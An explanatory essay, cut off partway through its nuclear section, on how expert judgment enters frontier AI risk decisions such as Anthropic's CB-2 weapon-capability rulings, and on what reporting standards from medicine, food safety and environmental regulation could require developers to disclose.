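# Reporting standards for expert judgment in frontier AI risk decisions

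## Where expert judgment enters a decision about an AI model

Companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, decide before each release whether the new model is too dangerous to offer, or safe only with extra protections. They base that decision partly on tests and partly on expert advice. They rely mostly on the experts when models already pass the tests, or when the harm has never happened and there is no data on it. Reporting standards for expert judgment are rules on what an organisation must disclose about this advice so that outsiders can check it.

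A decision from September 2026 shows why anyone would want such rules. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.1 could help someone build a new kind of chemical or biological weapon. The model's system card, which a developer publishes with a model to report its tests and safety findings, distinguishes two levels of danger. At the lower level, CB-1, a model gives significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. Anthropic already treats its recent models as having reached this level. At the higher level, CB-2, a model can replace one of the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a novel weapon.

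The automated biology tests were of limited use. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic counts as notable. On a set of virology questions with images, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. Two earlier models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5, scored 0.55 and 0.59 on that test, but an older version of it ranks them in the opposite order. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows a similar pattern on most public multiple-choice biology tests, where models scored mostly below human experts in early 2023 and have since clearly passed them.

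Anthropic asked specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity to work through attack scenarios with the model and rate its help from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks and a simple web search) to 4 (rare insight of the kind a world-leading expert could give). The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it a 0. Nobody gave it a 4, and Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of CB-2. Anthropic also ran two automated tests aimed at CB-2, but most of the weaknesses it cited, such as poor strategic judgment and a lack of new ideas, were ones that people noticed while working with the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with the conclusion but criticises how much it depends on what may be fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemistry,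 with no third-party check that Anthropic has disclosed.

### Elicitation, surveys and consultation

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting experts to state what they believe about an uncertain quantity, usually as probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which grew out of a workshop, uses the term only for formal methods that draw out judgments, combine them and quantify the uncertainty. The people who give the judgments form the panel, and they may be outside specialists, generalist forecasters or a company's own staff. The workshop's participants complained that experts are scarce and costly, and that few know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur.

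The Delphi method elicits expert judgment in repeated rounds. Each expert answers, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and each expert answers again. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) credits Dalkey and Helmer (1963) with the method's core principles: repeated rounds, anonymous feedback and controlled interaction between participants. Several AI risk studies use a variant called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", in which the experts discuss their first answers before revising them.

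An opinion survey also collects answers from experts, but it asks what they favour. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 people, 268 of them from an OECD expert network. The 166 who took part rated up to 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The statement that outside parties should be able to verify safety thresholds had the highest mean rating, 1.56. That figure measures support for a policy, not how likely something is, so no later event could show it to be wrong. The AI literature blurs this distinction, and Schuett and colleagues write that "expert elicitation studies" commonly use this kind of scale.

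Informal consultation is even less structured. A company talks to specialists with no fixed question and no rule for combining their answers. It is hard to know how much of current practice is informal in this way. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) lists expert consultations, surveys, workshops and tabletop exercises among the ways developers investigate extreme risks, but gives little detail on how they are run. The Mythos 5.1 ratings fall between consultation and elicitation. The experts gave individual scores on a fixed scale, but they stated no probabilities, and Anthropic describes no second round.

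### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

CB-2 is a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Developers publish such thresholds in safety frameworks, their policies on thresholds, tests and safeguards for their most capable models. A risk threshold limits the harm itself. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, define it by the likelihood and severity of harm, which in its simplest form comes to

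$$P(H \ge S) < p$$

where $H$ is the harm that a model causes over a stated period, $S$ is a size of harm, such as a number of deaths or a sum in dollars, and $p$ is the highest probability that the company or regulator will accept. American aviation rules hold the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. A regulator can also set several pairs of $S$ and $p$, so that larger disasters must be rarer.

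Some dangers, such as cyberattacks, exist without any AI model. For these Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the increase that the model brings:

$$P(H \ge S \mid \text{release}) - P(H \ge S \mid \text{no release}) < p$$

The second term needs a baseline, but it is unclear which one to use. The world without the model might have no current AI at all, or it might have competitors' models already on sale. The period also matters, because a limit on harm within twelve months would fit a company's yearly cycle but would not cover a weapons project that takes several years.

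Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, but they advise companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds for now because nobody can estimate the risks reliably. There are few past incidents, so the estimates have to come from modelling and expert judgment. Companies know what their models can do, while governments hold the intelligence on who might misuse them. The Frontier Model Forum reports the same gap from the developers' side. Nuclear engineers can often work from historical failure rates, whereas risk estimates for frontier AI are mostly qualitative, and the numerical ones often come from consulting experts. Respondents to the 2025 survey agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions to release a model (mean 1.22) and that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (mean 1.23). Their mean response on whether crossing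 a risk threshold should automatically block release was 0.00.

With a capability threshold, a developer doesn't have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe each time it releases a model, but someone must first judge which ability would make the risk intolerable. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, object that ability is only a proxy for risk. It reflects whether harm is possible but often leaves out who is trying to cause it and what defences they would meet, which makes the resulting safeguards harder to justify. Koessler and colleagues suggest setting risk thresholds first and deriving capability thresholds from them. In the survey, respondents outside the private sector mildly favoured linking the two in this way (0.70), while those inside it were close to neutral (−0.08).

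### Three points of entry

**Setting the threshold.** Experts may help set a risk threshold, which can later be revised. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), part of a periodic series in which the company argues how much catastrophic risk its models pose, lists new versions of two thresholds among the changes since the previous edition, one for the automation of AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. An error at this stage is serious because it applies to every later model. If the threshold is too high, a series of dangerous models can fall below it even when every test is run correctly. If it is too low, the developer spends money and restricts users to prevent harm that other obstacles would have prevented anyway.

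Older industries offer limited guidance on risk thresholds for AI. Koessler and colleagues report that the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion, depending on the industry and the country. The survey's respondents gave nearly equal, lukewarm support to justifying AI risk thresholds by expert opinion (0.63), thresholds from other industries (0.61) and cost–benefit analysis (0.59). They agreed much more strongly that conflicts of interest can influence the process (1.54). The questionnaire had no question on whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and Schuett and colleagues concede that it may have implied that they are.

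A threshold written in words also leaves part of the decision about where it lies until there is a model to assess. For Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without the model, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) accepted the ruling that this was below the CB-2 threshold, but asked what higher number would have crossed it.

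**Estimating the numbers in a risk model.** A risk model breaks a route to harm into steps and attaches a quantity to each. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) did this for attacks such as ransomware, using nine cybersecurity experts and two rounds of the IDEA procedure. For each step and level of AI ability, every expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. One ransomware model had ten steps and five levels of ability, which required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The work took weeks or months.

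Errors in expert estimates compound when a model multiplies the estimates together. If a panel puts each of ten factors 20 per cent too high, the result is about six times too high ($1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$). Independent errors would partly cancel out, but a bias shared by the whole panel would not. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), keeps the same experts for every factor in a model. This is sensible because estimating one factor helps with the next, but it also means that a shared bias can affect every factor. A decision-maker who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the estimates share a bias or whether the model's structure is wrong. The published intervals wouldn't reveal a structural mistake either, because they express an expert's uncertainty on the assumption that the model is right.

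**Ruling on a particular model.** The threshold is already fixed, and experts help decide whether a given model has crossed it, as with Mythos 5.1. Companies base some rulings about AI research partly on internal surveys of their own staff. If a ruling wrongly finds that a model has not crossed the threshold, a dangerous model is released. The error can also affect later rulings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released later in September, based its CB-2 ruling partly on the model's lack of improvement on several weaknesses that Anthropic had judged disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. If the experts misjudged those weaknesses in Mythos 5.1, the Opus 5.5 ruling rests partly on the same mistake.

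A mistaken finding of danger can restrict legitimate users. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that Anthropic had cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, while still barring work, such as virology and toxicology, that could serve either medicine or weapons.

Developers sometimes add safeguards even after ruling that a model is below a risk threshold, to limit the harm if that ruling is wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic ruled that Claude Mythos 5 was below CB-2, but it called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models and restricted access to the model's more sensitive biology abilities. It had done something similar in 2025 with Claude Opus 4. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* cites both cases in proposing published warning levels between the thresholds, so that outsiders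 could follow decisions about borderline models. The extra safeguards are sensible, but they make the company's actions depend less closely on the experts' verdict, so an outsider needs to know about both.

### What an outsider needs to see

Five factors determine whether someone outside the company can check a judgment at any of these points. The table shows how they apply to the expert ratings of Mythos 5.1.

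| Matter | What an outsider needs to know | What Anthropic disclosed for Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Panel composition | How many people took part, their fields, how the organisers chose them, and their ties to the company | Fields of expertise; three chemists; no stated total |
| Question wording | The exact question and answer scale | Both rating scales in full |
| Rounds | How often the experts answered, and what they saw in between | One set of scores; no second round described |
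| Dissent | Judgments that differ materially from the group result, with the reasons given for them | The one chemist's 0, with a few words of explanation |
| Aggregation | The rule that turned several answers into one result | A median for biology; no combined score for chemistry; no rule leading from scores to verdict |

This is fairly good on wording and poor on aggregation. The chemist's 0 shows why these matters should be reported together. With three chemists, a median would have hidden that score, while a mean would have let it lower the result by a full point. A reader who knows the score but not the chemist's field or reasoning can't tell whether the median or the mean would have been better. A disclosure of panel composition now also ought to make clear whether "experts" means people or language models, because *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* runs a simulated panel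 of language models alongside the human one.

Reporting a judgment well is different from making it well. The cybersecurity study describes its nine experts as a small convenience sample, meaning people who were easy to reach. This is a weak panel reported well, so readers can discount the results accordingly. A judgment can also be good but badly reported. Mowshowitz calls Anthropic's threshold rulings "a function of vibes" but thinks most of them come out right. Anyone can check the reporting by reading the document, but checking the judgment requires enough outcomes to measure calibration, which is the match between the probabilities experts state and how often the events happen. A catastrophe that has never occurred provides no outcomes, so outsiders have little to go on except the procedure.

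Koessler and colleagues warn that a company facing a risk threshold has an incentive to produce low estimates, and that the process is subjective enough to allow it. They suggest that regulators verify the estimates or require more assessors, including external ones, with different people estimating different steps. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires independent assessors in some circumstances. To enforce such requirements, a regulator needs a record of whom the company asked and what it asked them.

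## Reporting checklists in medicine, and whether they are followed

Medicine has spent much longer than AI companies working out what such a record should contain, because doctors and health services often have to act where no trial can guide them. In palliative care, randomised trials are often unethical or impractical, so there is little trial evidence for treating many symptoms. Jünger, Payne and colleagues report in *Guidance on Conducting and REporting DElphi Studies (CREDES) in palliative care* that many clinical guidelines therefore rest on expert opinion, often from Delphi studies, and that bodies including the World Health Organization have endorsed some of the results. Medicine usually ranks expert consensus as the lowest level of evidence.

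*ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration* (Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues, 2024) describes one common technique, the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method. A panel of 7 to 15 specialists reads a review of the literature. Each member then rates a medical procedure for a set of hypothetical patients on a scale from 1 to 9, where 9 means that the benefits outweigh the harms. The panel sees a summary of the ratings, discusses it and rates the procedure again.

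The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for public funding in England, weighs a drug's cost against its benefits over many years, but the trial may have followed patients for only a few. Different statistical models can give very different predictions of survival after the trial ends (Forsyth, Uttley and colleagues, 2025, *Structured expert elicitation for long-term survival outcomes in health technology assessment*). Clinicians therefore judge which predicted survival curve is plausible, or estimate how many patients will be alive at a given date. Sometimes there is no empirical evidence at all (Soares, Sharples and colleagues, 2018, *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*). In a NICE appraisal, the company that sells the drug submits these estimates, so its position is much like that of an AI developer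 that consults experts about its own model.

### Three checklists for consensus studies

CREDES, from 2017, came out of a review of palliative care studies and has 16 recommendations. *ACCORD (ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document)* (Gattrell, Logullo and colleagues, 2024) presents a 35-item checklist, developed with a Delphi panel, that covers any method of reaching consensus in health research, including ordinary meetings. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* (Niederberger, Schifano and colleagues, 2024) presents DELPHISTAR, a 38-item checklist intended for every variant of the Delphi method in those fields. The table shows what each one requires on the five matters an outsider needs to know about.

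| Matter | CREDES | ACCORD | DELPHISTAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel composition | Selection criteria, recruitment, expertise, response rates | Selection criteria, reason for the panel's size, who chose the members, conflicts of interest | Definition of an expert, selection criteria, recruitment, missing expertise, numbers invited and taking part in each round |
| Question wording | Design and piloting of the survey | How each question appeared, the answer options and, where possible, the whole questionnaire | Development, content and structure of the questionnaire |
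| Rounds | Number and design of rounds, with separate results for each | Purpose of each step and the feedback after it | Number and purpose of rounds, feedback, stopping rule, results of each round |
| Dissent | How the organisers dealt with a lack of consensus | No separate item | How the organisers dealt with dissent and unclear results |
| Aggregation | Definition of consensus, normally fixed in advance | Definition of consensus and the reason for it; how the organisers processed the answers | Definition of consensus; any weighting of experts |

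The three lists agree most closely on rounds and on the definition of consensus. They differ on wording, where only ACCORD clearly covers the answer options. An item on the types of scale got only 63 per cent support from the DELPHISTAR panel, so a study can comply with DELPHISTAR by describing its questionnaire in general terms. Omitting the scale would be a serious gap for the ratings of Claude Mythos 5.1, because readers cannot interpret a rating of 2 without it.

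ACCORD, CREDES and DELPHISTAR are all weakest on dissent. Under ACCORD, authors report the final result, for example as medians or ranges, and explain why they changed or removed any items. A range would show that somebody gave a 0, but not who or why. CREDES and DELPHISTAR cover how the organisers handled disagreement, but neither requires the dissenters' reasons. Jünger and colleagues do value disagreement that persists over several rounds, because it shows where experts see a complex issue differently. They suggest a separate paper for controversies that don't fit in the main one.

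CREDES also gives advice on running a study. Jünger and colleagues recommend that an independent researcher coordinate the panel if anyone on the research team has a conflict of interest. They also advise organisers to test all briefing material in advance, in case it steers the experts, and to have an outside board review the resulting guidance. ACCORD has no such advice, and Logullo and colleagues warn against using it to grade the quality or rigour of a study. Gattrell and colleagues restrict it to health research, so an AI company that adopted it would be using it outside its intended scope.

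### How a panel chose DELPHISTAR's items

Niederberger and colleagues developed DELPHISTAR by running a Delphi study. They used databases of published work to identify 1,072 people who had written at least five papers on Delphi studies or had been lead or senior author on a paper about the method. They emailed all of them a draft of 65 items, and 934 of the emails arrived. The first round had 91 participants, the second 69 and the third 56, so about one in twenty of the people originally identified took part in the final round.

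Participants rated the importance of each item from 1 to 7. An item entered the checklist when at least 75 per cent of the answers were a 6 or a 7. From the second round on, the organisers discarded any item that got a 6 or 7 in fewer than half of the answers. Between rounds they sent each participant the group's scores and their own earlier answers, and after the first round they also summarised the written comments.

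In the last round of DELPHISTAR, 42 of 56 participants gave a high rating to including a flow chart of the process, exactly the 75 per cent needed for the item to be accepted. Explaining how the organisers handled refusals and dropouts missed by one vote, although reports must still give the number of experts in each round. An item on the experts' competence, with conflicts of interest among its examples, reached 73 per cent and was also left out. Participants pointed out in several comments that competence is hard to define and measure, and a participant with that worry who still cared about conflicts of interest could give only one rating to cover both. ACCORD's panel approved conflicts of interest as a separate item. For a panel that a company recruits to judge its own product, conflicts of interest are probably the most important of the three omissions and inclusions described here, yet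 a report can meet DELPHISTAR in full without mentioning the experts' interests.

More than half of the checklist also rests on what was in effect a single survey. The organisers did not ask about an item again once it had passed, and 21 of the 38 items passed in the first round, before anyone had seen the group's answers. Gattrell and colleagues set a stricter rule, requiring 80 per cent agreement in at least two rounds, and four items that passed the first time fell short the second time. One item, on the role of patients and the public, had 87.5 per cent support in the first round, 73.1 in the second and 76.0 in the third. A rule like DELPHISTAR's would have accepted it after the first round. ACCORD's panel rejected it, and the eleven-member steering committee then restored it by a unanimous vote. Readers can judge that decision because Gattrell and colleagues published the three percentages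 and the committee's reasons.

A Delphi study of this kind can show what people who run Delphi studies think is worth reporting. It is weaker evidence about other fields, since 87 to 89 per cent of the participants worked in health sciences. The study also did not test whether the chosen items help readers tell a sound panel from a poor one. About half of the participants said they had answered partly by intuition and partly after consideration, and only about a third described their answers simply as considered. Husereau, Drummond and colleagues (2013), in *Consolidated Health Economic Evaluation Reporting Standards (CHEERS) statement*, used a similar process for a 24-item checklist on economic studies. They concede that their cut-offs were arbitrary and that a larger panel with a different composition could have produced a different list.

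### Agreement on a statement and the probability of an event

All three consensus checklists suit a study that ends in an agreed recommendation, such as which drug to try first. When experts instead estimate a quantity, the reader needs to know exactly what they estimated, over what period and under what conditions, how they expressed their uncertainty, and how the organisers combined their estimates into one.

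Iglesias, Thompson and colleagues (2016) used a two-round online Delphi process to write two sets of reporting criteria for expert judgment used in economic models, one for quantitative elicitation and one for Delphi studies that collect qualitative opinion. *Reporting Guidelines for the Use of Expert Judgement in Model-Based Economic Evaluations*, an entry in the EQUATOR Network's catalogue of health research guidelines, gives the totals as 16 criteria for elicitation and 11 for Delphi studies. The CHEERS checklist covers the values, ranges and sources of all the numbers in a model, but it has no item specifically on how experts arrived at them.

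In a kidney-disease study in the review by Forsyth and colleagues, experts first estimated the share of patients who would be alive after ten years, giving a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. They then estimated survival at twenty years on two assumptions, that 40 per cent or 70 per cent of patients had survived the first ten. A report needs this detail because an outsider told only that the question was "long-term survival" could not repeat the exercise or compare its results with later data.

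The reference protocol that Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) set out in *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* is a guide to running an elicitation. Forsyth and colleagues group it with the IDEA procedure because in both, each expert answers alone before a facilitated discussion, which limits the influence of a dominant speaker. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* also favours experts who know the subject over experts trained in probability, and questions about things that an expert might observe directly.

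*Reference Case Methods* reports a lack of empirical support for almost every choice of method, but still sets reference methods. That is reasonable for a health service that wants comparable submissions, although following the protocol shows only that an organisation used an agreed procedure. The summary of the 2021 report, *Structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making*, also says that decision-makers can interpret the protocol for their own circumstances, and presents this as an advantage. However, the more they adapt it, the less an outsider can learn about their methods from the protocol's name alone.

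NICE last updated its appraisal manual (NICE, 2022) in March 2026. According to *Use and Acceptability of Structured Expert Elicitation in NICE Technology Appraisals*, a 2026 conference abstract from the consultancy Lumanity, the manual recommends structured elicitation when an appraisal needs expert judgment, because it can reduce bias and describe uncertainty. A 2025 technical support document makes the same recommendation and gives the first specific method for survival estimates. Forsyth and its other authors consider a trained facilitator crucial.

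*Expert opinion in decision-making* (Uttley, Falzon and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest list of reporting items, part of a framework called INTEGRITY that was derived from a review of health studies. The 20 items include any training the experts received, what evidence they saw beforehand, whether they could revise their answers, and how the researchers weighted and combined those answers. The list covers aggregation better than the consensus checklists, but has no separate item for the exact definition of the quantity being estimated or for dissent.

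An AI company deciding whether a model has crossed a capability threshold mainly needs a checklist designed for quantities that experts estimate, such as probabilities. Suppose that ten specialists each believe there is a 20 per cent chance that a model can replace a world-leading weapons expert. If the company asks whether they agree that the model is below the threshold, all ten can say yes. The company could then report unanimous consensus, and properly document its definition of consensus, the number of rounds and the response rate. If it had asked the same ten people for a probability, they would have put the chance of a dangerous mistake at 20 per cent. Many decision-makers would find that far too high for a weapon that could kill thousands.

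Consensus checklists remain useful at the earlier stage, when experts help set a risk threshold. How much risk a society should accept is partly a question of values, so the percentage of people who agree is a meaningful result. But the estimates in a risk model are quantities, and a checklist designed for agreed statements would miss most of what matters about them.

### What audits of published studies found

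Jünger and colleagues examined 30 palliative care studies from 1997 to 2015 that used the Delphi method. Twenty-five defined consensus, and 22 had fixed a criterion for it in advance. At least 24 stated some basis for choosing their experts, most often membership of a profession or interest group, but this doesn't explain how the organisers found those particular people. Only five studies mentioned a pilot test of the survey, and six included a flow chart. Eight did not make clear how the organisers had used the answers from one round to design the next. Ten called their method a "modified Delphi", but only two specified what they had modified. Two of the 30 studies reported a single round, which makes them ordinary surveys.

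Of the 30 studies, 24 met at least nine of the twelve quality criteria, but some criteria were easy to meet, such as having a well-defined purpose, and none dealt specifically with dropouts. Gattrell and colleagues drew on a wider review of 18 earlier investigations into the reporting of consensus studies. Recurring problems in that review included missing response rates, definitions of consensus, and details of how the organisers chose the panel.

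Reporting is no better for elicited quantities. Forsyth and colleagues found six published studies and four NICE cancer appraisals that had used structured elicitation to estimate long-term survival. Most gave the number of experts and defined the quantity well. None of the six studies included the experts' declarations of conflicts of interest. Two of the appraisals stated that the company had collected declarations, but the public documents did not include them. None of the four appraisals explained how the company had selected its experts. Five of the nine exercises with more than one expert did not describe how the organisers had combined the answers. Only four of the ten exercises mentioned any training in how to express uncertainty.

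Some of the missing details may be in confidential appendices that NICE's committee could read. Forsyth and colleagues wanted to know what an ordinary reader could learn, so they did not contact the authors. Their results therefore measure public disclosure and may understate what NICE knew. The sample is also small, and two of the best-reported studies share several authors. Those two gave the experts' years in practice, share of time spent on patient care and number of patients treated in a typical month. Most of the others gave little more than a medical specialty.

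Uttley and colleagues looked at 23 studies that used expert input to assess health technologies, with methods ranging from informal consultation to structured elicitation. They rated four as describing their methods fully enough for someone else to verify or repeat them, and five as not doing so. The remaining 14 fell in between, often because the questionnaire or the original data were missing. Sixteen of the 23 studies had no protocol, including two of the four that described their methods fully.

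Uttley and colleagues also ranked six ways of consulting experts by rigour and sent the ranking to 80 specialists in research methods, of whom 11 completed the survey. The respondents barely agreed with one another. Their Kendall's $W$, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for complete agreement, was 0.04. Even so, for five of the six methods, the rank they chose most often (or one of two tied for most often) matched the proposed one. Uttley and colleagues reported the low agreement and did not treat the survey as validation. If they had published only the most common ranks, readers would have thought that the respondents endorsed the ranking.

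An audit of reporting assesses articles, which are an imperfect guide to the studies they describe. In Jünger and colleagues' audit, four studies had each produced more than one article, and articles about the same study met different criteria. The panel and procedure were the same within each study, so the differences came from the writing.

The audits provide even less evidence about whether the experts were right, and Jünger and colleagues warn that consensus does not necessarily mean a correct answer. An estimate of ten-year survival can eventually be checked against data, unlike an estimate of the risk of a catastrophe that has never occurred, but none of these audits made that comparison. Full reporting might even make a panel look worse than a badly reported one, because readers could see its weaknesses.

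### Whether a checklist improves reporting

The best evidence that reporting checklists work comes from their use in clinical trials. Niederberger and colleagues cite reviews in which use of CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomised trials, was associated with more complete reporting. Journals that endorse CONSORT may also have stricter editors, so the checklist may not explain all of the difference. Still, researchers are similarly tempted to leave out inconvenient details when they report trials and expert panels, and there is no obvious reason why a checklist would help with only one of them.

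The record is less encouraging for expert panels. Niederberger and colleagues write that CREDES brought no fundamental improvement in reporting, possibly because it was developed for palliative care alone. They base this on a narrative review, which is weak evidence of cause and effect. Forsyth and colleagues still found reporting gaps among the six elicitation studies they examined, all published between 2019 and 2023, at least three years after Iglesias and colleagues had published their criteria. It is too early to judge ACCORD and DELPHISTAR by these audits, because nearly all the audited studies came out before either checklist.

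Enforcement may explain much of the difference. Niederberger and colleagues expect the effect of DELPHISTAR to depend on whether journals require it and check that authors have used it. But Gattrell and colleagues report that only 15.7 per cent of the guidelines in the EQUATOR Network's catalogue mention a plan for putting them into practice. A medical journal can return a paper that omits the definition of consensus or the number of dropouts, whereas an AI company publishes its own system cards, so no editor can send back an incomplete account of an expert panel before it is published.

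## Official guidance in food safety, environmental science and nuclear power

An American company that wants to license a nuclear reactor must satisfy the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). NRC staff review the earthquake estimates in the application, and the NRC can send back the account of the expert judgment behind them. In European food safety and American air pollution regulation, public bodies commission the expert panels themselves and must then defend the results. Experts in all three fields usually give probabilities or ranges instead of voting on statements.

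### Food safety: from the question to the record

The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) assesses risks in food and animal feed for the European Union, while the European Commission mainly decides what to do about them. Under EFSA's *Guidance on Expert Knowledge Elicitation in Food and Feed Safety Risk Assessment* (2014), a working group of scientists first builds a model of the risk, such as the route by which a new bacterium in imported food could make people ill, and looks for published data on the quantities in it. The group records its search terms and sources, because EFSA prefers published evidence and wants a reason for turning to experts. A full elicitation of every missing quantity would take too long, so EFSA starts with a quick estimate of each one, tests which of them affect the model's result most, and reserves the expert panel for those.

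A steering group then takes over. It starts with some members of the working group, but EFSA separates the two tasks so that the people who need the number don't automatically run the exercise that supplies it. The steering group writes the question in units the experts know from their own work. Before looking for experts, it describes the kinds it needs and how many of each. Afterwards it compares the actual panel with this description so that readers can see what expertise was missing, which a list of names would not show.

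EFSA gives detailed instructions for three methods. In the Sheffield method, experts meet, discuss the evidence and try to agree on one probability distribution. In Cooke's method, each expert answers separately, and the method gives more weight to experts who did well on seed questions, to which the organisers already know the answers. The Delphi method suits panels that work remotely and in writing.

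Few experts can draw a probability distribution unaided, so a trained elicitor builds one from a handful of answers. In one of EFSA's examples, the unknown quantity lies between 0 and 100. The expert gives a 5 per cent probability that it is 5 or less, 50 per cent that it is 20 or less, and 95 per cent that it is 60 or less. The elicitor fits a smooth curve to these points, in this case a gamma distribution with shape 2.2 and rate 0.09. Under this curve, the value is about equally likely to be below 15, between 15 and 28, or above 28. The expert never stated these probabilities, so the elicitor reports them back, and the expert can revise the original answers. A report that gives only the final curve does not show how much of it came from the expert and how much from the elicitor's choice of curve.

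EFSA concedes that the same expert would probably give different answers if the organisers changed the wording or order of the questions, or asked on another day. It recommends rerunning the risk assessment with slightly different distributions to see whether the conclusion changes.

EFSA goes further on dissent than the medical checklists do. It warns that forcing experts to agree confuses consensus with certainty, and that methods that encourage views to converge can be "extremely dangerous" in risk analysis. When experts strongly disagree, EFSA says the organisers should report a separate distribution for each opposing group and a mathematical combination of them all.

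The record consists of three documents.

| Document | Readers | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Result report | The public, as part of the risk assessment | Final wording of the questions, including translations; method; names and affiliations of the experts; anyone who declined or took only a partial role; the result; departures from the plan; participants' complaints |
| Technical support document | Anyone who wants to review the process | Literature search; alternative framings of the question; how the organisers found and chose experts; training material; anonymous intermediate results; data analysis |
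| Expert feedback | The individual expert only | That expert's own answers, how the organisers used them, and any sign of bias or overconfidence |

The technical support document should be detailed enough for a reader to repeat the process with different experts. It should also record how the organisers reached their decisions. That record does not belong in the confidential expert feedback, which is meant to let experts check that EFSA used the right numbers.

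EFSA publishes the experts' names but reports their answers under neutral codes, because experts might adjust their answers if they expected pressure from companies or governments. The organisers also leave out an expert's background if only one or a few panel members share it. As a result, readers may be unable to check whether, for example, experts with ties to industry gave lower estimates than the others. Codes also offer little protection on a panel as small as the three chemists who assessed Claude Mythos 5.1. An AI company would also have to protect dangerous technical details, which codes for experts' names don't hide.

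*Online training courses on Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (Sahlin et al., 2024) describes EFSA training courses based on the 2014 guidance. The guidance was therefore still in use ten years later, but the courses don't show how closely EFSA's assessments follow it.

### Deaths from fine particles

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) used expert elicitation to estimate how many deaths a cut in fine particle pollution would prevent. These particles, known as PM2.5, are small enough to get deep into the lungs. *Expert Judgment Assessment of the Mortality Impact*, an article on the elicitation, notes that avoided deaths make up as much as 90 per cent of the monetary benefits in EPA's analyses of proposed air rules. An error in the estimate could therefore reverse the case for a rule.

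The agency already had epidemiological studies with confidence intervals, but these intervals mostly measure statistical error. The results could also be wrong because something other than particles caused the effect, or because researchers misjudged how much pollution people breathed. In 2002 a National Academy of Sciences panel encouraged the agency to account for such uncertainties too. According to EPA's appendices to the elicitation report, expert judgment was one of the methods the panel suggested.

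The consultancy Industrial Economics ran a pilot with five experts in 2003 and 2004, and then a full study with twelve. According to EPA's 2006 report, the project team also included analysts from the agency and from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews new regulations. *Expert judgment on the mortality impact of ambient fine particulate matter* explains that the organisers chose the twelve by peer nomination and questioned them in structured interviews. Peer nomination makes it harder for an agency to pick people who will support its rules. It can also favour well-known researchers who share the same assumptions, so a report should say who nominated the experts.

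The study reported a separate distribution for each expert. Suppose six experts expect a rule to prevent about 1,000 deaths a year and the other six expect about 9,000. The average is 5,000, which none of them believes. With all twelve estimates, an official can check whether the rule is worth its cost on every expert's view or only on some. Critics can make the same check, and nobody has to defend a formula for combining the estimates. EFSA mentions a similar argument, that the range of expert opinion may be at least as valuable as the combined result. The drawback is that officials still have to decide what to do when the experts disagree. If they choose an estimate privately, they are still aggregating the experts' judgments, but the public can't see how.

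*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) summarised comments on the study from six named reviewers. One of them, Granger Morgan, later wrote *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014), which separates topics on which experts know enough to make informed predictions from topics on which nobody does. A disclosure record can't make up for missing knowledge, but it could include the organisers' reasons for believing that their panel had relevant knowledge. This matters a great deal when the panel is assessing a catastrophe that has never happened.

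EPA's *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011) came five years after the particle study. It presents a task force's opinions and is explicitly non-binding, although a panel set up by the agency's Science Advisory Board reviewed a draft. The particle study is therefore better evidence of what a regulator can do than of what EPA's rules require.

### How one expert raised an earthquake estimate

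Nuclear regulators began relying on expert judgment in the 1970s. For the Reactor Safety Study (1975) and NUREG-1150, a study of severe accidents at five American plants published about fifteen years later, experts considered scenarios such as a loss of outside power. They estimated what might follow and how likely each sequence was. The NRC's *Practical Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Level 3 and 4 Hazard Studies* (2012) says that the early studies focused more on building risk models than on how experts were questioned.

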